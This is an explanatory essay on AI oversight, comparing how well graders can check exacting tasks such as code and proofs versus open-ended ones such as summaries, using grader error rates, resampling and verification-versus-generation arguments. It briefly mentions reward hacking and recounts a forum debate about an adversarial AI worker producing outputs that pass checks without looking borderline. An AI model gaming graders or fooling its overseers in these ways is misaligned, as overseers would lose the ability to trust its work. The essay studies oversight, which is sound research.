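# Whether AI oversight is easier for tasks with many acceptable outputs than for exacting ones

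## What are exacting and open-ended tasks, and what does overseeing them involve?

Overseeing an AI system means checking its outputs well enough to accept, reject, correct or reward them. People who use language models often do this informally, as when a programmer runs code that a model has written or an editor reads through its draft. Developers do it on a much larger scale, both to measure what a model can do and to train it.

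How hard it is to check an AI's work depends on the task. Open-ended tasks, such as summarising a news story or giving advice about a difficult colleague, have many good answers that differ in length, order and emphasis, and changing a few words in a good answer usually leaves it good. Exacting tasks include writing a computer program, a server configuration or a formal proof (one in a language that software can check step by step). In these tasks, one wrong character can make the whole output useless.

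There are reasons to think either kind of task is easier to oversee, but they concern different properties of a task. If most of what a model might write is acceptable, a checker has less to catch. But anyone can run a program to see whether it works, and advice can't be tested that way.

### What a grader does

A grader is whatever scores an output, such as a person, a test suite, a proof checker, a reward model (a neural network trained to predict human ratings) or an AI judge (a language model that scores another model's work). Anthropic's guide to testing, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, sorts graders into code-based, model-based and human. Code-based graders are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject valid answers that depart from the expected pattern. Model-based graders can handle free-form text, but they cost more and need calibration against people. Human experts are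 the standard for both, but they are slow and expensive.

A grader makes a false accept when it passes an unacceptable output and a false reject when it fails an acceptable one. Anthropic describes a false reject in a flight-booking test. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy that left the customer better off than the expected solution would have, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure. The specification, the written statement of what the grader checks, did not match what a customer would want.

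When a grader evaluates a finished output, someone acts on the verdict: they merge the code, publish the summary or pick one model over another. In reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, the verdict changes the model itself. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly documented language models, sets out the steps. The model writes a group of responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$ to the same prompt $x$. The grader gives each one a reward $r$, and the training algorithm subtracts the group's average:

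$$A_i = r(x, y_i) - \text{mean}\big(r(x, y_1), \dots, r(x, y_G)\big)$$

Training then makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem and two of them pass. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.25, so $A_i$ is +0.75 for each pass and −0.25 for each failure. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the group provides no training signal, so the Olmo developers drop such groups. A grader is therefore useful for training only when it gives different scores to some of the model's responses to the same problem.

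The same run used a different grader for each kind of task. For mathematics, software compared the final answer with a reference answer, a known acceptable output. For code, the grader ran test cases. For chat, an AI judge gave the response a score between 0 and 1, sometimes with a reference answer to compare against and sometimes without one. The subtraction above treats all these scores alike, so a poorly judged score changes the model as much as an equally large score from a sound test.

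Unit tests are the usual way to reward code. Each test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal example, a short script that saves the model's code next to the tests, runs them with a three-second limit, and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. A program that fails only on inputs outside the tests therefore gets the same reward as a correct one. To address this weakness, *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) replaces the tests with a program verifier, a tool that determines whether code meets a formal specification on every possible input.

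Training repeats the cycle of attempt, score and adjustment many times, which favours whatever the grader scores highly. Selection pressure is the strength of this effect. Under enough of it, a model may learn to get high scores without doing the intended task, which is called reward exploitation or reward hacking.

### The acceptable set and its density

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) define grading a response as deciding whether it belongs to the set of correct answers, a subset of all possible outputs of finite length. For tasks in general, the acceptable set is all the outputs that would satisfy what the task-giver wants, whether or not any grader recognises them. If the set has only one member, grading only requires comparing two strings, but usually the set has far too many members to list.

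The raw size of the set says little, since the space around it is vast as well. What matters more is density. Chandak and colleagues use the fraction $|A_Q|/|S|$, the chance that a string picked uniformly at random is correct. Language models don't pick uniformly, so a more practical measure weights each output by the probability $p$ that the model produces it:

$$\text{density} = \sum_{y \in A_Q} p(y \mid x)$$

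Density is the chance that a single attempt is acceptable, and it depends on the model as well as the task. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives the chance that Codex, an early code-writing model, would pass the unit tests for three short Python problems in one attempt. It was 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for decoding a string that another function had scrambled in groups of three characters. On average, Codex would need roughly one, six and two hundred attempts per success. These rates overstate density wherever a wrong program passes the tests.

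Codex solved 28.8% of the full set of 164 problems with a single attempt each. Four years later, the largest *Olmo 3* reasoning model scored about 91% on a version of the same set with more tests. The problems still had the same correct solutions, but a much larger share of the newer model's outputs were correct.

### Exacting tasks have many acceptable outputs too

Exacting tasks can have many right answers. Endless programs sort a list correctly, using different algorithms, variable names, layouts and comments. Proofs of the same theorem can use different lemmas, or the same lemmas in a different order. Chen and colleagues gave this variety as their reason for running code against tests instead of comparing it with a reference solution. They also found that wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones on a standard measure of textual overlap with the reference.

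Such a task is exacting because a very small change is enough to make an acceptable output unacceptable. In the Codex problem, the program must add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. If positions are counted from zero, the correct answer for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 is 12, because 5 and 7 are odd and are at positions 0 and 2. Changing one digit in the correct program can make it check positions 1 and 3 instead, and the answer becomes 1. Most one-word changes to a news summary leave it acceptable, but dropping a "not" or altering the number of casualties can make it wrong, so even an open-ended task can have exacting parts.

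An exacting task can therefore still have a high density of acceptable outputs. A strong model asked for a sorting function will nearly always write a correct one, although most small edits to its code would break it.

### Two reasons why many outputs may be acceptable

Sometimes one clear rule covers every acceptable output. "Write an odd number" has infinitely many right answers, and an overseer can check any answer by dividing it by two and looking at the remainder. Writing a sorting function is a harder task of the same kind, because many different functions are acceptable and everybody agrees on what a sorted list is.

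In other tasks, many outputs are acceptable because evaluators want different things. One editor wants a news summary to give the main facts in forty words, and another wants background and a quotation. Each may be strict. Many summaries would satisfy at least one editor, but few or none may satisfy all of them. Someone has to decide whose wishes count before any grader can be right or wrong, and better checking doesn't help with that decision.

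Missing information can look like this kind of disagreement. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) divides the uncertainty that remains about the right output once the prompt is fixed into two parts. The resolvable part comes from context that exists but is absent from the prompt, such as a codebase or a user's style preferences. The subjective part has no determinate answer. By this division, if the summary is for one of the editors, much of their disagreement can be resolved by finding out which one. That isn't possible for an advice column whose readers are unknown. Exacting tasks can have resolvable gaps too. Anthropic describes test tasks whose instructions didn't say where to save a script, although the tests looked in one particular place, so a good script could fail.

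### Four properties that the question runs together

Density is one property people have in mind when they call a task easy or hard to oversee. Three others often occur with it, but they don't have to.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks have clear criteria for success, on which experts reliably agree; fuzzy tasks lack them, and reasonable experts may disagree. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) suggests a rough practical test in which two experts each read the task description and write a checking program. If the description is complete, any solution that passes one program should pass the other.

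Plenty of real programming would fail that test. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of 60 software tasks, has 1,287 grading criteria. Only 44 of the tasks have deterministic checks, which are mostly the project's own tests. A quarter of the criteria concern whether the model avoided a plausible mistake, such as breaking a neighbouring feature, and others concern whether it reported truthfully on its own work. Bowkis and colleagues count writing code for an experiment as a crisp task, but add that seemingly crisp work often involves judgement about what to examine and how to present it.

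The reliability of human judgement is separate from clarity. People can tell whether a picture contains a bus without being able to write down how, so Bowkis and colleagues class this task as fuzzy but easy to supervise. In a hard-to-supervise task, human judgement is systematically flawed, so adding more judges doesn't cancel out the errors as it tends to when people err independently. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without supporting evidence. They class judging what research results imply as hard to supervise, and argue on that basis that automated research could hide serious errors. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* that work there on "hard fuzzy tasks" made little progress in 2025.

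Bowkis and colleagues class writing as easy to oversee. That seems right for style but doubtful for accuracy, because a reader who hasn't seen the original article can't tell whether a fluent summary is faithful to it. A long formal proof, by contrast, has perfectly clear criteria, but a person checking it by eye may well miss a gap.

The last property is how much time, effort or risk a check involves. A test suite for a small function runs in seconds. When Chandak and colleagues graded short exam answers by hand, with reference answers in front of them, they spent about a minute on each question in one set and five minutes on each in a harder set, where every question came with four responses. *benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that benchmarks contain too few fuzzy tasks because grading them takes scarce human effort. Developers can reduce that effort by having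 an AI judge score an output against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, as in the training runs of *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). A check can also be dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the AI Security Institute's alignment team, suggests that the lack of safe feedback from outcomes may be part of what makes a task fuzzy.

The table classifies six tasks by these properties. The entries are rough, and a better model or tool would change several of them.

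| Task | Density, for a strong current model | Criteria | Human judgement, unaided | Cost of a check | Why many outputs may be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An odd number | Close to 1 | Crisp | Reliable | Almost nothing | One clear rule |
| A sorting function | High | Crisp | Good on short code, weaker on unusual inputs | Seconds, with tests | One clear rule |
| A formal proof | High for textbook theorems, lower for open problems | Crisp | Poor on long proofs | Small with a proof checker, large by hand | One clear rule |
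| A firewall configuration | Falls as the network grows | Crisp once someone has settled the access policy | Poor on long lists of rules | Moderate; trials on a live network carry risk | One clear rule, given the policy |
| A news summary | High | Fuzzy | Mostly good, if the judge has read the article | Minutes of reading | Evaluators differ about what they want |
| A judgement about what an experiment shows | Uncertain | Fuzzy | Systematically flawed | Expert time, perhaps further experiments | Mostly neither: experts differ about what is true |

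A firewall configuration is a list of rules that determine which network traffic may pass. It is as exacting as code, because many firewalls apply the first rule that matches, so swapping two lines can expose a machine. But the criteria for a correct configuration are only as clear as the organisation's policy on who should be able to reach what, and the organisation may never have written that policy down.

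The experiment may well be an exacting task for which nobody has a dependable grader. Experts mostly want the same thing from it, a conclusion that the evidence supports, and a small overstatement can make that conclusion wrong. It looks open-ended, like the summary, because experts disagree about it.

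## Does a larger set of acceptable outputs make checking easier in principle?

A larger share of acceptable outputs makes a task easier to do, because more attempts succeed, but it doesn't necessarily make the task easier to check. A checker still has to decide whether each output is acceptable, and that can be hard even when most outputs are acceptable.

### Generating, verifying and matching

Chandak and colleagues compare these jobs using oracles, imaginary devices that do one job perfectly. A generation oracle takes a question and returns one correct answer. A verification oracle takes a question and a response, and returns 1 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise. An answer-matching oracle also takes a reference answer, and returns 1 if the response is equivalent to it. Job X is at least as hard as job Y if having an oracle for X would let you do Y.

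If a question has exactly one correct answer, such as "What is 17 times 23?", anyone with a generation oracle can check a response by using it to generate the answer, 391, and comparing the two. Generating is therefore at least as hard as verifying. Someone with only a verification oracle must find the answer by trying candidates one by one, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the answer. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 candidates and an eight-digit PIN has 100 million.

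Comparison still works if the one answer has several forms, such as 0.5 and 1/2, as long as a matching oracle can recognise them as equivalent. It fails when a task has correct answers that aren't equivalent. If the task is to name a multiple of 7, the generation oracle might return 14 when the response being checked is 21. Both are correct, so the mismatch is no evidence against 21. When many outputs are acceptable, even a perfect ability to do the task doesn't provide a way to grade other attempts at it.

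What a larger acceptable set does help with is search. Suppose someone draws strings at random from the set $S$ of all possible outputs and verifies each one until a draw lands in the acceptable set $A$. Each draw succeeds with probability $|A|/|S|$, so the average number of checks is

$$\frac{1}{|A|/|S|} = \frac{|S|}{|A|}$$

The search takes $|S|/|A|$ checks on average, which is 10,000 for the four-digit PIN and 2 for an odd number. If each check takes effort $c$, the search takes $c\,|S|/|A|$ on average, and a larger $A$ doesn't reduce $c$.

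Chandak and colleagues give two examples in which $A$ is large but $c$ is very different. One is the odd number, which takes a single division to check. The other is to produce two graphs that are *not* isomorphic. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Producing a non-isomorphic pair is trivial, because a graph with three lines is never isomorphic to one with four. Drawing the graphs at random also works. If a coin flip decides each possible line between ten points, two such graphs will be isomorphic at most about once in ten million tries.

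Checking an arbitrary pair of graphs can be much harder. Two graphs may have the same number of points and the same number of lines at each point, and still differ in structure. The obvious method is to try every relabelling of the points, but there are 3.6 million relabellings for ten points and more than two billion billion for twenty.

Chandak and colleagues call this checking problem NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would have consequences for other problems that most complexity theorists think unlikely. In 2015 László Babai announced an algorithm for graph isomorphism that runs far faster than exponential time. The example still supports a weaker claim, because producing a non-isomorphic pair takes no skill, while reliably checking an arbitrary pair takes a sophisticated algorithm.

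### What a reference answer is worth

When a question does have a single correct answer, handing that answer to the grader helps enormously. Chandak and colleagues tested this on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, using answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Software that compares mathematical expressions with the known answer provided the ground truth. The researchers then measured how well other graders agreed with it, using Scott's $\pi$, which corrects for agreement by luck:

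$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of answers on which the two graders agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each passed answers at random at the two graders' average pass rate. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 when given the reference answer, while DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion, scored only 0.72 without it. Since about half of the answers were correct, $P_e$ is close to 0.5, and these scores mean roughly 1 or 2 wrong verdicts per hundred for the small model and 14 for the large one. DeepSeek v3 rose to 0.98 when it was also given the reference, so the missing information explains nearly all of its deficit. The comparison favours matching somewhat, because the ground-truth software also compares answers with the reference, but that is a sound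 way to determine correctness on problems with one right answer.

The reference helps because the judge then only has to check whether two expressions are equal. Without it, the judge has to work out whether the answer is right, which on these problems is about as hard for a model as solving them.

The researchers found the same pattern on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two sets of exam questions with answers in ordinary language. Two of the researchers graded about 800 responses from each set by hand. Recent models with a reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Models without a reference answer did worse, and for the strongest of them, more than 80% of the errors were wrong answers that they accepted as correct.

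These results cover only questions that both graders considered specific enough to have a unique answer, which were 493 of the 800 sampled MMLU-Pro questions and 126 of the 198 in GPQA-Diamond. The restriction matters because a reference answer is useful to the extent that it represents all the acceptable answers. Suppose the good answers to a question fall into four groups, and a model's good responses are spread evenly across them. A flawless matcher with one reference answer would wrongly reject three quarters of the good responses. More references would help, but only where somebody can list enough of them.

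Some tasks are simpler to check without a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues consider a request for a graph in which the shortest route between two marked points has a given length. A great many graphs qualify, so a matcher would need all of them as references and would have to test the response for isomorphism with each. A direct check just follows the lines outward from one marked point and counts the steps to the other. They also exclude translation, summarisation, theorem proving and coding from their matching method, a list that contains both open-ended and exacting tasks. Code and proofs can be run or checked directly, so the grader loses little by not having a reference answer, but for a summary the grader may have only judgement to rely on.

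A single reference also makes scores noisy, as Majumdar shows for grading by exact match. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, each with three equally common good answers, one of which the benchmark's makers happened to choose as the reference. A model that always gives a good answer would score around 33. Two such models could easily finish five points apart by luck, and a second run with newly drawn references could reverse their order. Majumdar proves more generally that when a task leaves the output undetermined, the correlation between models' scores on two independent runs is always below one.

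### Easy to produce, hard to check

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (John Wentworth, 2022) argues that checking a solution is not, in general, easier than finding one. Many people who think about overseeing AI expect it to be, just as it is easier to test a password than to guess it. Wentworth argues that this intuition comes from a biased sample, because people who study computation spend much of their time on problems in the class NP. These are roughly the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so checking is easy for them almost by definition.

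Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This task is easy and has infinitely many acceptable outputs, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no checking procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

Several readers thought the comparison unfair because it sets writing one program against judging all of them. Somebody who wants to write a program that halts will normally write one that obviously does. If it contains no loops and no functions that call themselves, a checker can quickly confirm that it halts. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, made a similar objection to an argument that the halting problem makes it impossible to guarantee control of a superintelligent AI. Programmers routinely predict some of what a particular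 piece of code will do, and they can write code in a style that makes this easier.

Other readers pointed out that "easy to check" in NP means easy to check given some evidence, and Wentworth's imagined programmer hands over a program with no evidence that it halts. One of them offered semiprimes, which are products of two primes, as a better example. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but checking that an arbitrary large number is a semiprime seems to require factoring it. This difficulty disappears if the person who made the number must provide the two factors, since multiplying them and testing that each is prime are both fast.

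The graph example works the same way. If someone draws one graph with three lines and another with four, anyone can check the pair by counting the lines. Some pairs are hard to check, but a cooperative producer would have no reason to submit them.

### Refusing borderline outputs

In the longest exchange under Wentworth's post, one commenter turned this into a general defence of delegating work to AI. Suppose the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A worker can make a twelve-inch pile. If the worker presents one of 6.0000001 inches, the overseer can ask for a taller pile instead of finding very precise instruments and settling what "tall" means for a heap of loose grains. Similarly, someone who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back.

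An opponent in the thread replied that this assumes the worker isn't trying to fool the overseer. An adversary will search for outputs that pass the check and don't seem borderline to the person checking, so nobody sends them back.

The commenter had observed that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. The opponent answered that reviewers and investigators have an easier job because nobody expects them to catch everything, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence. The commenter responded that nobody would be competent to write papers on those terms either, and that a meaningful chance of being caught is enough for delegation.

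That last claim seems right when the prospect of being caught will deter the worker and one missed error does limited damage. It is less reassuring for exacting tasks such as securing a server, where one missed vulnerability can be enough to let an intruder in, however many others the reviewer found.

The commenter conceded that the attacker has an advantage in security, since a flaw may be in only one place while the reviewer must search everywhere. But once someone points out a flaw, confirming it is usually quick, and other AI systems could point flaws out. A third reader objected that confirming flaws one at a time never establishes that none remain.

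The commenter had also looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and reported that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once someone explained them. The opponent didn't think this proved much, because flaws that nobody can recognise would also go unnoticed as counterexamples. The commenter suggested looking for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to see, in areas where the truth eventually comes out. If a reviewer can't follow the argument that some code is vulnerable, the person making the argument can attack the system and show that it works. This is a good answer for software, but it is hard to think of an equivalent demonstration for career advice.

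The thread contains two different claims, that checking is easier than doing and the stronger claim that checking is easy. In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, believes something close to the stronger claim, and that this is why the two differ about handing problems to AI. An overseer needs checking to be feasible, which the weaker claim doesn't guarantee. For example, if solving a problem would take a century and checking the solution would take a decade, checking is ten times easier but still impractical.

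How much an overseer can gain by refusing depends on how many good outputs would be left. Measurement gives a simple model. Suppose a length must be within $t$ of a target, and the overseer's tape measure may be off by as much as $m$ in either direction. To be certain that the true length is acceptable, the overseer should pass only readings within $t - m$ of the target. The share of the acceptable range that survives this stricter rule is

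$$\frac{t - m}{t}$$

Suppose the tape is accurate to within 1 mm and the overseer rejects any item that might be out of tolerance. If a rug may be up to 50 mm too long or too short, the overseer can accept readings across 98% of that range and will rarely reject a good rug. For a shelf with a tolerance of 2 mm, the overseer can accept readings across only half the range. For a machine part with a tolerance of 0.5 mm, no reading can show that the part is within tolerance, so the overseer will reject every part unless they get a more accurate instrument.

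The same reasoning applies to outputs that don't lie along a scale. If a model's news summaries are acceptable nine times out of ten and clearly acceptable eight times out of ten, insisting on a clearly acceptable one raises the average number of attempts from 1.1 to 1.25. Now suppose one attempt in a hundred repairs an obscure fault, and the reviewer can recognise only a tenth of the working repairs. Insisting on a repair the reviewer can recognise raises the average from 100 attempts to 1,000. If the reviewer can't follow the only repair that works, more attempts won't help, but the reviewer could still ask for evidence, such as a test that fails before the repair and passes after it.

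When a task has many acceptable outputs, an overseer can require one that is easy to check, even if the task is exacting. A reader of Wentworth's post gave the example of websites that publish what their users write. It is easy to write harmless HTML, the code behind web pages, but hard to verify that an arbitrary piece of HTML is harmless. Most sites therefore refuse HTML and accept a simpler format such as Markdown, in which users can still say nearly everything they want to. This works because there are so many ways to write an acceptable post.

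The opponent's point about adversaries still stands. A margin of safety protects the overseer only on the qualities the overseer measures. If a buyer measures only a rug's length, a dishonest seller would get the length exactly right and use cheaper dye. Asking for another attempt may even make matters worse if clear, good outputs are rare, because a larger share of the outputs the overseer finally accepts will only look clear.

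### When evaluators accept different things

So far the acceptable set has been fixed, but for some tasks it changes with the person judging. Majumdar shows formally that a deterministic verifier cannot be right for every evaluator on these tasks. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ the output, and $c$ the subjective context that the evaluator brings, such as taste. The evaluator accepts the outputs in a set $A(x, c)$. A deterministic verifier takes only $x$ and $y$ as input, so for a given prompt it always accepts the same set, $A_V(x)$. If $A(x, c)$ differs between two evaluators, $A_V(x)$ can equal at most one of their sets, so the verifier must be wrong about some output for at least one of them.

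When the two editors disagree about news summaries, a verifier that passes the forty-word version makes a false accept by the standards of the editor who wants background and a quotation. If it fails that version, it makes a false reject by the other editor's standards. Majumdar adds that a verifier can accommodate any number of acceptable summaries, so their number isn't the obstacle.

Majumdar's proposition is a little too strong. It assumes that the output an evaluator would produce depends on $c$, and the proof concludes from this that no verifier can be perfect. But if people are asked to write down an odd number, one may prefer 7 and another 13, yet each will accept the other's choice, and dividing by two is a perfect check for any answer. The result needs the further condition that evaluators differ in what they would *accept*. Majumdar could also repair it by counting all odd numbers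 as the same output, as the paper does with programs that behave identically.

The distinction is useful in practice because variety in what people write is easy to observe and easily mistaken for disagreement about what is good. Ten journalists will write ten different summaries of the same story. A fixed grader could in principle get every case right if each journalist would be content to publish any of the ten, but no fixed grader could if each would publish only their own. Finding out which is true requires showing the journalists one another's work and asking which summaries they would publish.

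Even when evaluators disagree, an overseer can sometimes use the same tactic as with the sand and accept only outputs that every evaluator would accept. Such a verifier is imperfect by Majumdar's standard because it rejects summaries that only one editor would accept, but it never passes one that either editor would reject. If the editors' acceptable sets overlap widely, few summaries are lost this way. If one editor won't go beyond forty words and the other insists on three paragraphs, the overseer has nothing to accept.

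## How do rare acceptable outputs affect a grader that makes mistakes?

A grader with fixed error rates can be dependable on one task and almost useless on another. Suppose it passes 5% of unacceptable outputs and fails 10% of acceptable ones. A model makes 10,000 attempts at a task, and 1% of them are acceptable. The grader passes 90 of the 100 acceptable outputs, but it also passes 495 of the 9,900 unacceptable ones. Only about 15% of the 585 outputs that pass are acceptable. Doctors face the same problem when they screen for a rare disease, because even an accurate test gives more false positives than true ones if nearly everyone who takes it is healthy.

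In general, let $p$ be the density of acceptable outputs, $f$ the false-accept rate (the share of unacceptable outputs that pass) and $m$ the false-reject rate (the share of acceptable outputs that fail). Of all attempts, a share $p(1-m)$ are acceptable and pass, and a share $(1-p)f$ are unacceptable and pass. The chance that a passed output is acceptable is therefore

$$\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)f}$$

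The table shows how this chance falls as density decreases for the grader above, and how low its false-accept rate would have to be to keep the chance at 95%.

| Density $p$ | Chance that a passed output is acceptable ($f$ = 5%, $m$ = 10%) | False-accept rate needed for 95% ($m$ = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 4.7% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 0.05% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 0.005% |

At a density of 0.001, the grader can afford to pass only about one unacceptable output in 21,000.

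It is easier to see why if we write the same formula as odds:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-m}{f}$$

The left-hand factor is the odds that an output is acceptable before anyone grades it. The right-hand factor depends only on the grader and is 0.9/0.05, or 18, in this example, so a pass always multiplies the odds by 18. This raises even odds to 18 to 1, but odds of 1 to 999 to only 18 to 999.

When $p$ is small, false accepts matter much more than false rejects, which mostly just lead to another attempt. At a density of 0.01, eliminating false rejects raises the chance that a passed output is acceptable from 15% to only 17%, whereas halving the false-accept rate raises it to 27%.

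### Why exacting tasks can still come out ahead

Acceptable outputs can be common even on an exacting task if the model is good at it. Suppose a model writes a correct sorting function 95 times in 100, and the grader passes 5% of incorrect functions and rejects 10% of correct ones. Then 99.7% of the functions that pass are correct.

However, the grader's error rates change as the model improves, because a better model's mistakes tend to be more plausible. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) point out in *The Future of Facts* that "Banana" is far easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured this effect on HumanEval, the 164 Python problems that Chen and colleagues used to test Codex. The original tests served as the grader, and a much larger set of tests determined which solutions were correct. Across 17 models, the original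 tests' false-accept rate rose with the model's skill, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o.

The strong model's wrong programs pass the tests far more often than the weak model's, but a higher density of correct programs can more than make up for this because it leaves fewer wrong ones to pass. If the weak model were right one time in ten and the strong one nine times in ten, and the tests never failed a correct program, 88% of the weak model's passing programs would be correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's.

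For graders that give a score, some of the problem comes from where the pass mark is set. Iyengar compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 on competition mathematics, using 19 reward models as graders. At a fixed pass mark, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's under 16 of the 19. When the pass mark was reset for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this happened under only 9. This adjustment can't be made to a test suite that only returns pass or fail.

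The other advantage of exacting tasks is that some have graders with a very low $f$. If a proof checker passed one bad proof in a million and failed a tenth of the good ones, 99.9% of the proofs it passed would be good even at a density of 0.001. If an AI judge passed half of the bad news summaries it read and also failed a tenth of the good ones, about 94% of the summaries it passed would be good at a density of 0.9. A false-accept rate that high is plausible. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that, on reasoning problems in ordinary language, both of the AI judges it compared passed more than half of the strongest model's wrong answers.

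Rare acceptable outputs are a problem when $f$, the rate at which the grader accepts bad outputs, is not well below $p$, the share of outputs that are acceptable. For a formal proof of a hard theorem, $p$ can be tiny but $f$ even smaller. The worst case is a task where good outputs are rare and only a fallible judge is available, such as a subtle security review that no tool can do.

### Trying again until something passes

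If acceptable outputs are rare, the natural response is to sample more outputs. When a fraction $p$ of outputs is acceptable, a model needs about $1/p$ attempts to produce one. Those attempts include about $(1-p)/p$ unacceptable outputs, and the grader wrongly accepts a fraction $f$ of them. If $p$ is 0.001 and $f$ is 5%, the grader makes about 50 false accepts for every acceptable output the model produces.

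Iyengar gives the exact probability of ending up with a correct output after $N$ attempts. If $s = p(1-m) + (1-p)f$ is the share of attempts that pass, and the system submits one of the passing outputs at random, the probability is

$$\frac{p(1-m)}{s}\,\Big(1 - (1-s)^N\Big)$$

The part in large brackets is the chance that at least one output passes the grader, which approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The fraction in front is the acceptance formula, which doesn't depend on $N$. With $p$ = 0.01 and the usual error rates, a hundred attempts contain at least one acceptable output 63% of the time. But the system submits an acceptable output only 15% of the time, whether it makes a hundred attempts or a million.

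Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan had pointed out this ceiling two years earlier. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), they asked whether a weak model could match a strong one by trying again until its code passed the tests. They collected at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval, used the original tests as the grader, and counted a program as correct if it also passed the larger hidden set. The weaker the model, the more often its passing programs were wrong. For many of the weaker models, the share of passing programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt, so no amount of resampling could close the gap. This is consistent with Iyengar's later finding, because Iyengar measured how many wrong programs pass rather than how many passing programs are wrong.

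They also asked when to stop trying. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed lost a chosen number of points, and giving up scored 0. There was no penalty for making more attempts. When a wrong program lost 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models shown. With larger penalties, it was sometimes best not to try at all.

Such a limit follows from the acceptance formula. If a wrong output does $c$ times as much harm as a right one does good, submitting is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds $c/(1+c)$, which is 80% when $c = 4$. A grader that multiplies the odds of being right by 18 reaches 80% only if the density is above about 0.18.

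More attempts do harm because tasks differ. On any single task, the chance that a passed output is right is the same at the hundredth attempt as at the first. But imagine that half of a set of tasks have a density of 0.9 and the other half 0.001. After one attempt at each, nearly all of the passes come from the easy half, and 94% of the passed outputs are acceptable. If the model keeps trying until it has a pass on every task, half of the passes come from the hard tasks, where only 2% are acceptable, and the overall figure drops to 51%. Stroebl and colleagues found that most of their problems were likewise either very easy or very hard for a given model. A model's average success rate can hide this split. Iyengar notes that Llama-3-8B solved an average competition problem 27% of the time, which would imply a 96% chance of at least one success in ten if all problems were equally hard. The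 real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, more recently measured how small $f$ has to be. Bae divided a fixed budget of attempts among many problems in mathematics, code and formal proof, and used a related model's past success rates to choose which unsolved problem to try next. On the hardest set, this method solved 27% of the problems, compared with 14% when they were taken in turn. Bae then added grading errors on four hard sets, where 1% to 9% of attempts succeeded. Failing a fifth of the correct answers hardly affected the gain, but passing 2% of the wrong answers cut it by about 40%, and passing 5% nearly eliminated it. Each problem left the pool as soon as any answer passed, and at 5% a problem the model cannot solve has a 56% chance of leaving with a wrong answer within 16 attempts.

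Checking each output several times and taking the majority verdict lowers $f$ when most judges reject most wrong answers, but can raise it when most judges accept the same wrong answers. If nine judges each passed 5% of bad outputs, and their errors were independent, a majority would pass only about 0.003%, low enough even for a density of 0.001. But judges make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of competition problems got past at least six of eight AI judges. Taking a majority of nine calls instead of one slightly raised the false-accept rate on those problems, from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it lowered the rate by a quarter.

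### Taking the highest score

Many graders produce a score instead of a verdict. In best-of-$N$ sampling, a model writes $N$ outputs and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Increasing $N$ or training longer on the same scores strengthens the selection pressure.

Suppose each output's score is partly its true quality and partly unrelated noise. The output with the highest score will tend to be better than average, but it will also tend to have been lucky with the noise. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work this out for the case in which quality and score both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of $\rho$. The expected quality of the chosen output, in standard deviations above the average, is

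$$\rho \times \mathbb{E}[\text{highest of } N \text{ scores}] \approx \rho\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

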